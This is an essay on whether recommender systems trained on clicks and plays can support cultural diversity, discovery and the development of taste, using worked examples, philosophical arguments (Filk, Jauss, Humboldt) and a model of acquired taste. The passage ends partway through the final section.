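# Whether recommender systems trained on user feedback can serve diversity, discovery and the growth of taste

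## How recommenders learn from behaviour, and what cultural goals ask of them

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Streaming services, online bookshops and public broadcasters all use them. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the field to the early 1990s. In 1992 researchers at Xerox PARC built Tapestry, an email filter that used other readers' opinions, and in 1994 the GroupLens project began matching readers of online news with like-minded "neighbours" and recommending what the neighbours had rated highly. GroupLens asked people for ratings, but most systems now rely on records of what people do. A feedback-trained recommender learns what to show a person from how people responded to earlier recommendations, mostly through clicks, plays, skips and return visits.

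This may be enough for a shop that wants to sell more. Cultural institutions usually also hope that people will encounter varied work, discover things they did not know, and over the years come to enjoy what they once could not. Whether a system trained on clicks and plays can support any of these goals depends first on how it works.

### From a click to a ranked list

Recommenders learn from logs of what users do. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), which describes a ranking system that Netflix has tested on its members, puts the company's log at hundreds of billions of events: plays and their length, thumbs up, titles saved for later and titles abandoned. Such measured use is usually called engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) defines engagement as behaviour that arises in ordinary use and that someone believes to correlate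 with value to the user, the platform or others.

Viewing behaviour is only loosely correlated with what viewers like. Someone who played a film to the end may have loved it or fallen asleep. Someone who didn't play it may have disliked the look of it or never noticed it, and Castells and Jannach point out that most data of this kind record only the interactions that happened, with no negative entries. Engineers also edit the log before training a model on it. Netflix's team removes very short plays as noise and condenses older history into a brief summary. This is sensible for accuracy, but a viewer's hesitant first try at something unfamiliar may well be removed as noise too.

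The system uses the log to work out a position for every user and every work in a numerical space, called the embedding space, where closeness predicts a good match. The classic method is matrix factorisation, which *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explained after the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. Each position is a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. When Koren and his colleagues factorised Netflix's ratings, the first dimension ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the second ran from formulaic mainstream films to quirky independent ones.

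Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Take a user at (0.9, 0.1) and two works, A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1). To predict how well a work suits the user, multiply the matching coordinates and add the results:

- score for A = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- score for B = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

A goes to the top of the list. Now suppose the user clicks on something, and count a click as 1. The error is the difference between 1 and the predicted score. Leaving out a small penalty term that keeps the numbers from growing, the rule in Koren and colleagues' article is:

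new user position = old position + step × error × position of the work

With a step of 0.1 and the works held still, the two possible clicks have rather different effects.

| The user clicks on | Predicted score | Error | New user position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.91, 0.10) |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.90, 0.19) |

The surprising click moves the user nine times as far as the expected one, but A still has a wide lead. B would need twenty-one clicks in a row, with no other activity, to rank first.

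The full method also moves the works, so one person's behaviour affects other people's lists. The same click on B shifts B from (0, 1) to about (0.08, 1.01), which raises B's score for a second user at (0.9, 0.1) from 0.1 to 0.17, even though that user has done nothing.

Large services add stages around this core. In the common design described by Stray and colleagues, a fast first pass cuts the catalogue to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each one, typically by combining the predicted chances of several user responses with other signals. A last pass reorders the top of the list, often to avoid repeating the same kind of item. Netflix's GenRec replaces thousands of hand-made inputs with a written description of the member's history, which a language model condenses into a list of numbers. The system still compares those numbers with a learned position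 for each title.

Then people respond, the log grows, and engineers retrain the model, which they have to do often. Netflix trains GenRec's underlying model rarely and its ranking stage much more frequently. In Li and colleagues' offline tests, the ranking stage improved accuracy by 35 to 50 per cent over a fresh underlying model, and by about 80 per cent once that model was two weeks old.

### The feedback loop

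People can respond only to what reaches them. If the service in the example has room for one recommendation, it shows A every time, and the user's second coordinate stays at 0.1 however much the user would have liked B. The low estimate looks stable because the service never tests it by showing B. Search, front pages and friends' advice provide some outside evidence, but there is still a feedback loop, because the previous version of a recommender produces a large part of the data engineers use to retrain it.

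The feedback loop's effect on variety is harder to establish than its mechanism, and much of the evidence comes from simulations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) reports that simulated users behaved more and more alike as the loop repeated, and that the users whom the system served worst had become the most alike. But in one simulated setting in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender that learned from its own recommendations made users *less* alike than one that learned from randomly chosen pairs of users and items. So the loop does not necessarily narrow everyone's consumption. The results depend heavily on what a modeller assumes about users, and only data from real users can show which assumptions hold.

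### The next click and the next year

A system can predict the next choice very well and still be of little use. Konstan and Terveen (2021), in *Human-centered recommender systems*, recall an example from their late colleague John Riedl, in which a supermarket could achieve a very high purchase rate with a printed sign telling customers to buy bananas and bread. Almost everyone would buy them, because they had meant to anyway.

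Engineers therefore try to reward longer-term outcomes than clicks. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compares training on the next item with training on the total value of a session. The next-item model was somewhat better at predicting what people went on to choose. The session model scored higher on long-term value, but that value is an estimate that relies partly on a model of how users would have responded.

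Netflix says it aims beyond the single session, for long-term satisfaction and retention, and Li and colleagues warn that training on raw behaviour could favour binge-watching over discovery. Their remedy is to weight the training examples so that a play counts for more if similar plays in past data were associated with members returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. This changes what the system learns. But long-term measures are noisy and slow, so the weights are based on proxies, and much of what these represent is continued use. Someone can subscribe happily for ten years without a change in taste. Retention and cultural growth may often go together, but a company that optimises for retention has no particular reason to notice when they don't.

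### Exploration and A/B tests

A recommender has to show B to the user at (0.9, 0.1) to find out whether that user would like it. Exploration means showing a work whose appeal to the user is uncertain, in order to learn about it. A common technique treats each work as a slot machine with an unknown payout. It mostly plays the machine that has paid best, but keeps trying the others at a controlled rate. Exploration makes recommendations worse at first because uncertain ones fail more often, and any benefit comes later.

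Services judge such changes by A/B tests, which compare results between randomly chosen groups of users who get different versions of a system. These tests can detect very small effects. Netflix ran GenRec on about 10 per cent of its traffic for four weeks and found an improvement of 0.006 per cent in its core measure, which was statistically significant at that scale. The test could not detect effects that Netflix did not measure or that take longer than four weeks to appear.

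Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), who worked at Google on a short-video platform with billions of users, give two reasons in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* why exploration fares badly under these conditions. The first is that its benefits take time to appear. The second is that they spread to the comparison group. If exploration in the test group helps an obscure video reach its audience, the video becomes easier to recommend in both groups, and the difference between them disappears. The team therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that, say, 5 per cent of users explored a separate 5 per cent of the catalogue.

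In the test group, Su and colleagues reserved places for new and little-seen videos, and counted only the responses a video earned after this special treatment ended. The number of videos that passed 100 positive responses within a week rose by 119 per cent. Over three months, the number that passed much higher thresholds, from ten thousand to ten million, rose by about half. The reserved places had evidently helped people find videos they wanted that the ordinary system had rarely shown. Su and colleagues also link a larger stock of findable videos to more satisfied daily users. They call reserving places in this way item exploration, because it gathers knowledge about works. They set aside user exploration, which looks for new interests in a person and is closer to taste.

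### Placing a work that nobody has played

A new work has no plays, so the recommender can't use behaviour to place it in the space. This is the cold-start problem, and it matters for culture because every unknown artist faces it at first.

The general solution is to train a model on older works to predict position from sound, text or images, then use it to estimate where a new work belongs. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) describes a production system that links a new item to similar older ones and uses their connections to recommend it. In live tests, new items reached people faster. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) describes also reserving one slot for recent or little-seen items on a platform with billions of users.

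In music, the artist's name is a better guide to who will like a new song than its sound. In *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation*, Tamm, Meehan and colleagues (2026) start with the average position of the artist's earlier tracks and adjust it according to which of those tracks the new one resembles. Methods that used the artist in this or a similar way were more than twice as accurate as those that used audio alone. In the two-dimensional example, a song by an artist whose earlier work lies around (1, 0) would start near there and rank high on our user's list, while a similar recording by an artist from the other end of the space would start far down. This is usually a good guess, but it also directs a new song to the artist's existing audience. Tamm and colleagues tested only artists who had a history in the data, so a debut still has to rely on audio, a reserved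 slot, or someone's decision to feature it.

### What diversity can mean

Diversity is the easiest of the cultural goals to measure, but people measure different things under that name. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) distinguishes the variety of content, the structure of the industry that supplies it, and what each person sees. The last is exposure diversity, the variety of works people encounter as opposed to the variety on offer. A catalogue may hold music from every country while a listener's home screen shows music from only two, and buying more titles would not help that listener.

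Diversity of exposure can be measured at two levels. Individual diversity is the variety within one person's consumption, and aggregate diversity is the variety across everyone's. If ten listeners each play a single genre, all different, individual diversity is as low as it can be, while aggregate diversity is ten genres. If a recommender then leads all ten to listen only to the same three popular genres, individual diversity rises from one genre to three and aggregate diversity falls from ten to three.

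In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated shoppers using periodically retrained recommenders, starting from the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers. Individual shoppers' purchases became more varied, while total demand became concentrated on fewer items. The simulation covered shopping rather than culture, and its shoppers followed a modelled rule of choice. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any claim that a recommender "increases diversity" unless it specifies whether diversity increases for each user or across all users together.

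Measuring diversity also requires deciding what makes two works different. A standard measure scores how dissimilar each pair of works in a recommended list is, then averages the scores. Those scores can be based on genre, language, period, mood or position in the embedding space, and a list can look varied on one of these and monotonous on another.

### Discovery, and what comes after it

Castells and Jannach illustrate the difference between diversity and novelty with Enya's "Orinoco Flow" and AC/DC's "Highway to Hell". The pair is diverse because the songs are so unlike each other, but it isn't novel because almost everyone has heard both. Novelty can mean that few people know a work or that it differs from what a particular person has played before. Researchers usually reserve "serendipity" for a recommendation that is both surprising and valuable to the person who receives it.

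Discovery, as a cultural goal, means meeting and taking up a work, artist or genre that is new to the person. Taking up is the harder part to observe. Tamm and colleagues usefully score their system separately on new tracks by artists the listener already knew and on those by artists new to the listener, which made up about 48 per cent of the test plays in one dataset and 35 per cent in the other. But they count each pairing of listener and track only once, so repeat plays drop out. A listener who hears one fado song on a playlist and never returns to fado scores the same as one who is searching for other fado singers three months later. Only the second has a new interest, and to see it researchers would need to follow people for months and separate what they sought out from what the system kept serving them.

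### Growth of taste and the idea of Bildung

Taste can also change in a deeper way than by adding items. A 2009 model by Koren and colleagues lets a user's position drift over time, so that a fan of psychological thrillers can become a fan of crime dramas, while the works' positions stay fixed. But it treats all drift alike. Growth of taste is a lasting change in what a person can appreciate, and it often begins with something the person does not enjoy yet. A listener may stop a difficult string quartet forty seconds into the first hearing, which the log records as a skip.

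Such growth is part of a larger process that the German tradition calls *Bildung*, usually translated as "education" or "formation". Its best-known theorist is Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian scholar and official who helped found the University of Berlin in 1809–10. In a fragment on Bildung from the 1790s, Humboldt described a person's task as linking the self to the world in the freest and liveliest interplay possible. The powers of a mind need something outside themselves to work on, and the person changes by working on it. Humboldt's essay on the limits of the state, from the same decade, gives two conditions for this development, freedom and a variety of situations, because even a free person develops poorly in monotonous surroundings. Bildung in this sense is the formation of a person through encounters that change how they understand themselves and the world, rather than just a store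 of knowledge or a list of respectable works, and nobody can do it for someone else. Some philosophers now argue that recommenders block it by design. Humboldt's two conditions are already in tension for anyone who builds a recommender, because respect for freedom is a reason not to prescribe what people should watch, but variety may not arise by itself.

### Who wants this, and the case for leaving people to choose

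Public service media, the broadcasters with a legal duty to serve the whole public, have held such goals for a century. John Reith, the BBC's first director-general, wrote in 1924 that "few know what they want, and very few what they need." The BBC's current royal charter requires it to inform, educate and entertain all audiences. The treaty between the German states that governs the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF requires their programmes to serve *Bildung*, among other things, though in a statute the word means education in the everyday sense as much as in Humboldt's. These broadcasters have begun to devise their own measures for recommenders.

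States also hold a version of this goal. In 2005 the members of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted a convention on the diversity of cultural expressions by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. It affirms a state's right to support its own culture and commits its parties to try to give people access to diverse expressions from their own country and abroad. This commitment is mainly about supply and access, and does not cover what each person chooses. Commercial platforms also want some diversity, because bored users leave and small creators who never find an audience stop supplying work, according to company statements collected by Bengani and colleagues. Spotify has also spoken of helping users acquire new tastes.

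An opposing view holds that people's choices are the best evidence of what is good for them. It draws on revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938 as a way to infer what people prefer from what they buy, without asking about their inner states. Samuelson's theory described demand, and it supports conclusions about welfare only if we also assume that people generally choose what serves them. In the same decade, William Hutt popularised the phrase "consumer sovereignty" for the principle that consumers' choices should direct what producers make. In 1986, a British government committee under the economist Alan Peacock applied this principle to broadcasting, holding that viewers and listeners are the best ultimate judges of their own interests. The committee still wanted public money for worthwhile programmes that a market would fail to supply.

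Recommenders strengthen this position in one respect: a broadcast schedule imposes one selection on everybody, whereas a personal list can serve the lover of Bulgarian choirs as well as the football fan. Anyone who overrides the list also has to decide which works are better for people, and that judgement tends to reflect their own education and social class.

Behaviour is imperfect evidence of what people value. Stray and colleagues note that the two can differ because of cognitive biases, missing information or lowered expectations. The feedback loop adds to the problem, because a user who chooses work A without ever seeing work B reveals nothing about B. If the recommendations have also changed what the user likes (a preference shift), later clicks partly reflect the system's own influence. These problems do not show that a broadcaster or a ministry would judge better. John Stuart Mill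 proposed a test that still relies on people's own choices, which was to ask those with real experience of two pleasures which they prefer. For a recommender, that would mean giving more weight to choices people make after a fair chance with unfamiliar work than to those they made before it. An ordinary log holds few such choices, because someone first has to give users that chance.

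## The argument that recommendation keeps out what is foreign to us

Mill's test depends on someone giving people a fair chance with unfamiliar work. In *Inexistent*, Christian Filk (2026) argues that a feedback-trained recommender cannot do this, however varied its lists become. Filk writes on media education, and his argument here is conceptual, with no empirical study. Cultural critics such as Byung-Chul Han and Hartmut Rosa had already complained that people now meet little that is truly other than themselves. Filk tries to supply the mechanism they left out, and looks for it in the embedding space.

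### Why people need a world that does not yield

The argument begins with the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner, who compared animals and people in a 1928 book. In his view, an animal lives from its own centre and coincides with it. A person has a centre too but also stands outside it, and so has a body as well as being one. Plessner called this condition eccentric positionality. It leaves people unfinished, so they must use language, tools, institutions and other cultural forms to make themselves into what they already are.

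Filk also argues that everyone can see themselves from the outside, but that it takes friction to make them do it, and some surroundings supply more friction than others. Writing and print changed those surroundings too, but Filk thinks recommenders are new because they minimise friction and anticipate the user. People in such a world see their own preferences reflected everywhere, and nothing forces them to see themselves differently.

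This is close to Humboldt's account of Bildung, but Filk gives media a very large role in personal development. We still meet resistance in illness, bereavement, jobs and other people, whatever a streaming service plays. Losing that resistance in music or film could still matter for taste, but it would not by itself stop anyone from developing as a person, although some of Filk's sentences come close to implying that it does.

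### The unfamiliar and the foreign

Only some new things provide this friction. To describe them, Filk draws on Bernhard Waldenfels, a German phenomenologist (a philosopher who describes how things appear in experience). Waldenfels uses the word *Widerfahrnis* for something that happens to people and affects them before they can grasp it as anything in particular. In *From Intentionality to Responsivity* (1999), he calls responding "the genuine way in which we encounter the alien as alien" and holds that it involves more than understanding.

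A new song by an unknown indie band is unfamiliar to an indie fan, who still knows at once what sort of thing it is. In the first few minutes of Japanese Noh theatre, the same listener may already be reacting without knowing whether the performer is singing or speaking, or whether the piece has properly begun. Filk would call only the experience of Noh an encounter with the foreign.

Filk then contrasts offers with demands, and says that recommendations are always offers. An offer is made to suit what people are presumed to like, so whether they accept or decline it, they only confirm their preferences. A demand comes uninvited, and people have to respond before they know what is being asked of them.

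The link to Bildung comes from Hans-Christoph Koller, a German theorist of education who draws on Waldenfels. Koller describes Bildung as a change in how people relate to the world and to themselves, which happens when they face problems they cannot solve with their existing means. Filk takes these problems to be encounters with the foreign. If recommenders exclude the foreign, they also exclude the encounters that would start Bildung.

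### A work without a coordinate

The argument's technical premise is that an embedding space is built entirely from recorded interactions, so a work that nobody has played has no position in it. Filk adds that the dimensions themselves come from past behaviour, so some kinds of work cannot be placed along any of them. An improbable recommendation is still a point in the space, though a distant one, while foreign work lies outside its dimensions. Filk holds that neither better data nor larger models would bring such work into the space.

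Filk calls the foreign "inexistent" rather than suppressed, which explains the article's title. Loosening a filter would let through anything it had suppressed, but Filk thinks there is nothing here to let through. The absence affects some cultures more than others, because the people whose behaviour fills these spaces have been mostly Western, English-speaking and urban. But Filk expects the exclusion to remain even with perfectly equal access.

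Filk concedes that individual systems do explore, that new items force some randomness on them, and that people still have experiences of foreignness. The thesis covers only platforms and feeds, where scale changes the nature of the process. Filk dates the closure from about 2012, when algorithmic feeds became the main way culture circulated, and considers it reversible.

These concessions fit badly with the premise. If the exclusion follows from the mathematics, it should affect a small bookshop's recommender as much as a global platform's, and it should have begun with the models of the Netflix Prize, before 2012. If it depends on scale, it is a matter of degree, and we would need to know how much of what people hear, watch and read reaches them through feeds, and how much through friends, schools, radio and festivals. Filk gives no figures for this. The scale version is easier to believe,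 but no conceptual argument can establish it.

### Stiegler, and the seminar as a remedy

Filk distinguishes this diagnosis from that of the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler. Stiegler argued that digital media take over remembering, expecting and attending, so that people lose practice in them. He also thought of technology as a *pharmakon*, Greek for both poison and remedy, which schools and other institutions could turn to better use. In Filk's comparison, the technology Stiegler describes weakens a muscle, while a recommender changes the space in which the muscle might move. Lessons in concentration would help with Stiegler's problem, but not if people have nothing foreign to concentrate on.

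Filk therefore asks institutions to change the conditions under which people encounter things. They should allow time for works that do not connect with anything at first, and keep some spaces free of profiling so that nobody has decided who visitors are before they arrive. They should also arrange encounters that are not filtered by similarity, for example through a curriculum.

Filk's model is the seminar, where a group discusses a text that nobody chose on the basis of the members' past behaviour. As Filk says, this guarantees nothing, but it leaves room for something to happen. Teachers also anticipate their students' reactions, and few would set a text they expected to be too hard for everyone in the room. But they prepare for a group and have no log of how each member has reacted before. A cinema season or a radio programme meets the same standard, so the remedy could apply well beyond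 classrooms. Unlike these, a seminar includes other people who expect you to have something to say, which makes a difficult text much harder to skip.

### Can recommenders place what nobody has played?

Taken literally, the claim about unplayed works is wrong. Engineers already estimate positions for new works from their sound, text or artist, and some platforms reserve places for them. Editors can also put a work on everyone's front page without consulting any profiles. Filk's contrast with Stiegler has a similar problem, because it relies on the claim that the technology keeps no trace of what it excludes. Even if the log keeps no trace of a work, the catalogue still holds the recording and its description.

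The lack of a coordinate is also a poor sign that a work is foreign. A catalogue can contain thousands of tracks that have no coordinate because nobody has played them, yet sound like everything else in it. A well-known album of Tuvan throat singing may have a very exact position because its admirers play it often, and still astonish someone who has never heard such a voice. According to Suhrkamp's summary of *Phenomenology of the Alien*, one of the Waldenfels books on which Filk relies, the strange lies at the borders of given orders. An embedding space and a listener's habits are different orders, so a work can be well inside the embedding space and still be far outside what the listener is used to.

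The claim about missing axes is stronger. A model that places a new work by its sound can only estimate its position on axes that past behaviour has already fixed. If people value the work for a quality that no axis tracks, the model will place it by its other qualities. *Artificial Intelligence, Music Recommendation, and the Curation of Culture* (Born, Morris and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a workshop with researchers and people from the industry, suggests how this could happen in music. Computer models of music usually describe features such as pitch contour, tempo and beat, which suit recordings of commercial pop, and they treat the track of three to five minutes as the normal unit. In many traditions, much also depends on the body, the place, and the interaction between performers and audience. A model could give exact coordinates to a recording of a long ritual song and still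 miss most of what the song's own listeners care about.

Still, people can improve a bad description. Engineers can add dimensions, bring in descriptions by specialists, and retrain the model once more of the tradition's own listeners use the service. Some of what listeners value may be impossible to represent in numbers, but a recommender can suggest a work without representing everything valuable in it.

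Filk anticipates the objection that media have always been selective, and replies that an unprinted text still existed elsewhere and that someone could still make a programme that was not broadcast. Recommenders, Filk argues, determine what is culturally available at all. This contrast is hard to accept because an unrecommended song also exists elsewhere, and listeners can often find it by searching the same app. Born and colleagues point out that radio DJs and the iPod's shuffle button once caused similar excitement and fear.

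Even libraries rely on similarity. In *If You Liked That, You Will Love This*, Tosca (2023) recalls growing up in a working-class family and reading through a school library by moving between books that were near each other on the shelf or shared a genre or author. But Tosca also finished dull books, partly because there was no other book to read that day and partly in the hope of a passage that would make it all worthwhile. A streaming service removes the first reason, since something easier is always available. This supports Filk's intuition about friction, although the cause here is abundance, not a missing coordinate.

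### If every recommendation is an offer

Filk could accept most of this and still defend the conclusion. Filk says the claim concerns the form of the encounter and does not depend on what the training data contain or how wide a range a system can recommend. However strange the throat singing sounds, it reaches the listener as a predicted match, because a system has calculated that this listener will probably like it.

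Exploration makes this reply hard to defend. A service that explores shows someone a work because it does not know whether they will like it, yet on the screen the work looks like any other recommendation. If the calculation behind a recommendation is what makes it an offer, then an item the service picked at random is not an offer, and neither is an editor's choice shown to every user, so a platform can deliver something other than offers. If what matters is how the work's arrival feels to the listener, someone has to ask listeners, because the question cannot be settled mathematically.

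In *Recommender systems as cultural technologies*, Born (2022) criticises other theorists for similarly inferring users' experience from a platform's design. She uses the sociologist Madeleine Akrich's distinction between the user designers imagine and the real one. Her example is the Roland TB-303, a synthesiser released in 1981 to provide bass lines for solo guitarists. It failed at this, but a few years later the Chicago trio Phuture bought one cheaply, experimented with its controls and helped to create acid house. Born wonders whether the example still applies, since a recommender has no knobs and its workings are hidden, so people may have less room to use it in unplanned ways.

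Börnchen and Pause (2025), in *Empfehlungsalgorithmen beobachten* ("Observing recommendation algorithms"), draw on studies in which users notice an obviously unsuitable suggestion, form theories about how the system works, and change their behaviour to get better results. These users are hardly the passive recipients Filk describes. But Börnchen and Pause also report that platforms simulate chance, partly because suggestions that fit too well seem creepy. Filk could fairly answer that a company still arranges these seemingly chance suggestions for its customer.

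One could still define anything that arrives through a platform as an offer. No evidence could then count against the thesis, but we would also learn nothing from it about what happens to people. To test the thesis, we need a sign of a demand that does not refer to the channel. Koller's account provides one, in which a person meets something that their existing means cannot handle and afterwards understands or hears things differently.

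Researchers could choose works that most participants find baffling and randomly assign people to encounter them in a personal feed, in a fixed programme that is the same for everyone, or in a seminar. Some months later, interviewers who did not know each person's group would ask what had changed, and listening records would show what people had since sought out. The fixed programme would separate the effect of not being profiled from the effect of teachers and company. If the feed changed people about as often as the programme did, Filk's claim about offers would be wrong where it matters for Bildung. If people in the feed group skipped and forgot the works that stayed with the others, Filk would be largely right, even though every work had a coordinate. Filk cites no such comparison.

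### Tastes that are still forming

Born and colleagues make a less sweeping criticism in their white paper. In their account, recommenders presuppose a listener who faces far too much music and needs help choosing. The systems model this person from single acts, such as plays and skips. They allow for changes in taste, but only changes that follow patterns in the combined behaviour of millions of other listeners. Born and colleagues argue that this leaves out tastes that change abruptly, or through rebellion against what a person used to like.

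Elsewhere Born and her co-authors say that designers treat listeners as if their tastes were already formed and they wanted only more of the same. This needs some qualification, since every click slightly changes how a recommender represents the user's taste. But the recommender treats each updated taste as something to satisfy. It doesn't model how that taste might develop next, or favor recommendations that would help it develop.

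Born and her co-authors draw on the German literary historian Hans Robert Jauss for a different picture. In *Literary History as a Challenge to Literary Theory*, Jauss (1970) argues that readers approach any new book with a "horizon of expectations" formed from its genre, other books they know, and the difference between literary and everyday language. A book may satisfy these expectations, disappoint them or go beyond them. Jauss calls the gap between the expectations and the work "aesthetic distance" and uses it as a measure of artistic value. If the gap is small, readers do not have to change, and the book comes close to what he calls "culinary" art, which gives people what they already enjoy. In *Don Quixote*, by contrast, Cervantes arouses the expectations of a chivalric romance in order to parody them.

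Jauss's main example is two French novels about adultery, both published in 1857. Ernest Feydeau's *Fanny* went through thirteen editions in a year. Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* was at first less successful, although Flaubert was tried for obscenity over it. *Fanny* had the personal tone of a confession, while Flaubert's cool, impersonal narration shocked the same public. A small circle of readers recognised *Madame Bovary* as a turning point. As its audience grew, people learned from it to read differently, and they began to find Feydeau's flowery style unbearable.

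A recommender trained on the responses of 1857 would probably have put *Fanny* at the top of most lists. But it might also have found Flaubert's small circle of admirers and recommended *Madame Bovary* to people with similar habits, which a bestseller list could not do. A model that compared descriptions of the books would have matched the two novels, since they share a subject, a period and a reversal of the usual roles in a story of jealousy. Many admirers of *Fanny* would then have been recommended *Madame Bovary*, and some would have opened it and found a way of telling a story that they did not know how to interpret.

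Such a reader gets a work that matches the prediction and also makes a demand on them, which Filk's scheme rules out. Jauss also denies that any work is absolutely new to its readers. They need prior knowledge to make sense of it, and a work can only upset expectations that it has first aroused. If he is right, Bildung does not require something from outside every category. It may need only a work that people can almost take in with the means they have, which is also a natural reading of Koller. According to *Key Theories of Hans Robert Jauss* (2018), on the study site Literariness, Jauss also expected such reading to shape how readers understand the world and how they behave.

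The two criticisms have different consequences for design. Filk objects to prediction itself, which a better recommender would only do more cleverly. Born and her co-authors object to what designers choose to predict and reward, and designers could change that. For instance, they could plan a series of works that each go a little beyond the last, as a good teacher does, and judge the result over months. They could also ask editors which works depart from the conventions of a genre, because plays and skips reveal little about this.

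Such a system would be hard to build. Jauss's distance depends on the audience and the time. He observes that masterpieces become so familiar that readers need special effort to notice what is remarkable about them, so a list of classics would not work. Distance is not enough either, since an incompetent film also defies expectations. And if engineers still rewarded the system for listening time, it would soon learn how much surprise keeps people listening, which may not be the amount that changes them. But researchers can investigate all of these problems, and they could find that a particular design had failed.

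### Elitism and paternalism

If good works exceed what people expect, someone has to decide whose expectations are too low. The word "culinary" makes the pleasure of getting what one wanted sound faintly shameful. Tosca distinguishes between taste, which is what a person happens to like, and Taste with a capital letter, which is what a society honours. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that the ability to appreciate honoured works comes largely from upbringing and class. A large Australian study that Tosca cites found that education and occupation strongly influence taste. Institutions that try to form people's taste may therefore be teaching them the preferences of one class.

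A recommender can do the same. Tosca searched Amazon for *Don Quixote* and followed its suggestions. The first round included Dostoevsky, Orwell, Dumas, Mary Shelley and Voltaire, and the next, reached through *Crime and Punishment*, added Tolstoy, Kafka, Jane Austen and Shakespeare. This was one person's test from one starting point, but a school could have produced much the same list. Schools do not always succeed with such lists. Tosca quotes a 1914 complaint that pupils left with an aversion to the classics and went back to newspapers and light novels.

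Born and her co-authors reject the charge of elitism. They say taste develops in popular and folk music as much as in art music, and they want editors to judge a work by the standards of its own genre. For example, a dance track can go beyond what dance fans expect. They also want editors to draw on communities of knowledgeable listeners and answer to them. Filk answers the charge by arguing that the remedies concern how people encounter a work and don't prescribe particular works. Filk also wants institutions to counteract the platforms' Western bias, which suggests that the aim is not to defend the European canon.

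These answers deal fairly well with the ranking of genres. But Jauss's standard is also biased towards innovation. In liturgical chant and much folk music, performers may want above all to do a familiar thing well, and their listeners may want the same. There is also nothing wrong with playing the same album every night to fall asleep.

Paternalism is a separate objection. People may not want to be improved, even within a genre they love. Filk accepts that teachers decide what other people will encounter before those people can choose. Born and colleagues reply that recommenders already embody strong assumptions about their users, even though they are presented as merely serving them. This is true, so there is no neutral service to go back to, though an editor's assumptions may be no better. It is more useful to ask whether people know what is happening and can refuse it. Students who join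 a seminar know that someone else will choose the text. Streaming services could meet the same condition by letting listeners ask for more demanding music, telling them when they are getting it, and letting them turn it off.

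## A model in which accurate recommendations leave taste stuck

Born and her co-authors complain that recommenders satisfy a taste without helping it develop. The economist Samsun Knight makes a similar complaint without ranking one taste above another. Knight's *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how much enjoyment people get over many years from a platform that predicts their next choice. In the model, people can get less enjoyment from a very accurate platform than from one that makes some mistakes.

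Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* illustrates the idea with hip-hop. The genre grew out of block parties in the Bronx in the 1970s. Black radio stations were reluctant to play it for years, even after "Rapper's Delight" proved in 1979 that it could sell, and it took two decades to become the best-selling music in America. Knight imagines a recommender controlling how people found music in 1978. The service tries some early hip-hop on listeners used to disco and funk, few of them respond, and it drops the genre. Its prediction that these listeners don't enjoy hip-hop is accurate, but they haven't yet heard enough to start enjoying it.

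A personalised service might have done better by starting with the dancers in the Bronx, as it might have with Flaubert's first admirers. Human gatekeepers also resisted hip-hop. So the story explains Knight's assumption about taste better than it shows what a recommender would have done.

### Enjoyment that rises and then falls

In a 1988 theory of acquired tastes, the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy described past experience of a good as "consumption capital", which raises a person's future enjoyment of that good. In their model more experience is always better, but Knight adds that people can have too much. Some exposure to a style teaches a listener to appreciate it, a great deal more makes it stale, and a break restores some of the pleasure.

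A simplified version needs only two equations, written here in a different notation from Knight's. Let q be how good a style is for a listener, leaving familiarity aside, and let k be how familiar the listener is with it.

- enjoyment of the next play = q + g(k)
- familiarity one step later = r × k, plus 1 if the platform has just played the style

The function g rises to a peak and then falls. The simplest such function is g(k) = ak − bk², which peaks at k = a/2b. The number r lies between 0 and 1, so familiarity fades while the platform plays something else. Knight measures welfare by adding up a listener's enjoyment over a long period, giving somewhat less weight to later enjoyment.

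The platform's goal is engagement, which depends on enjoyment. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two kinds of platform that Knight simulated. One accounts for how familiarity works but optimizes only for the near future. The other does not account for familiarity and treats high engagement as proof of high quality.

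### What a short test misses

An invented example shows the problem with short-term planning. A listener knows genre A and has never heard genre B. Successive plays of A give 5, 6, 7, 6 and 5 points of enjoyment, then 4 every time. Successive plays of B give 1, 3, 6, 9, 8 and 7. For simplicity, familiarity never fades, so enjoyment depends only on how often the listener has already heard the genre.

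A system that always picks the better next play starts with A, because 5 is more than 1. It never leaves, because even a worn-out A gives 4. A more patient system plays the order A A A B B B B B A B. Their running totals are:

| Plays so far | Always the better next play | The patient order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 19 |
| 5 | 29 | 22 |
| 6 | 33 | 28 |
| 7 | 37 | 37 |
| 8 | 41 | 45 |
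| 9 | 45 | 51 |
| 10 | 49 | 58 |

An A/B test that stopped after five plays would show that the patient system gave 24 per cent less enjoyment, and the company would reject it. The two systems are level at the seventh play, and the patient one is well ahead by the tenth.

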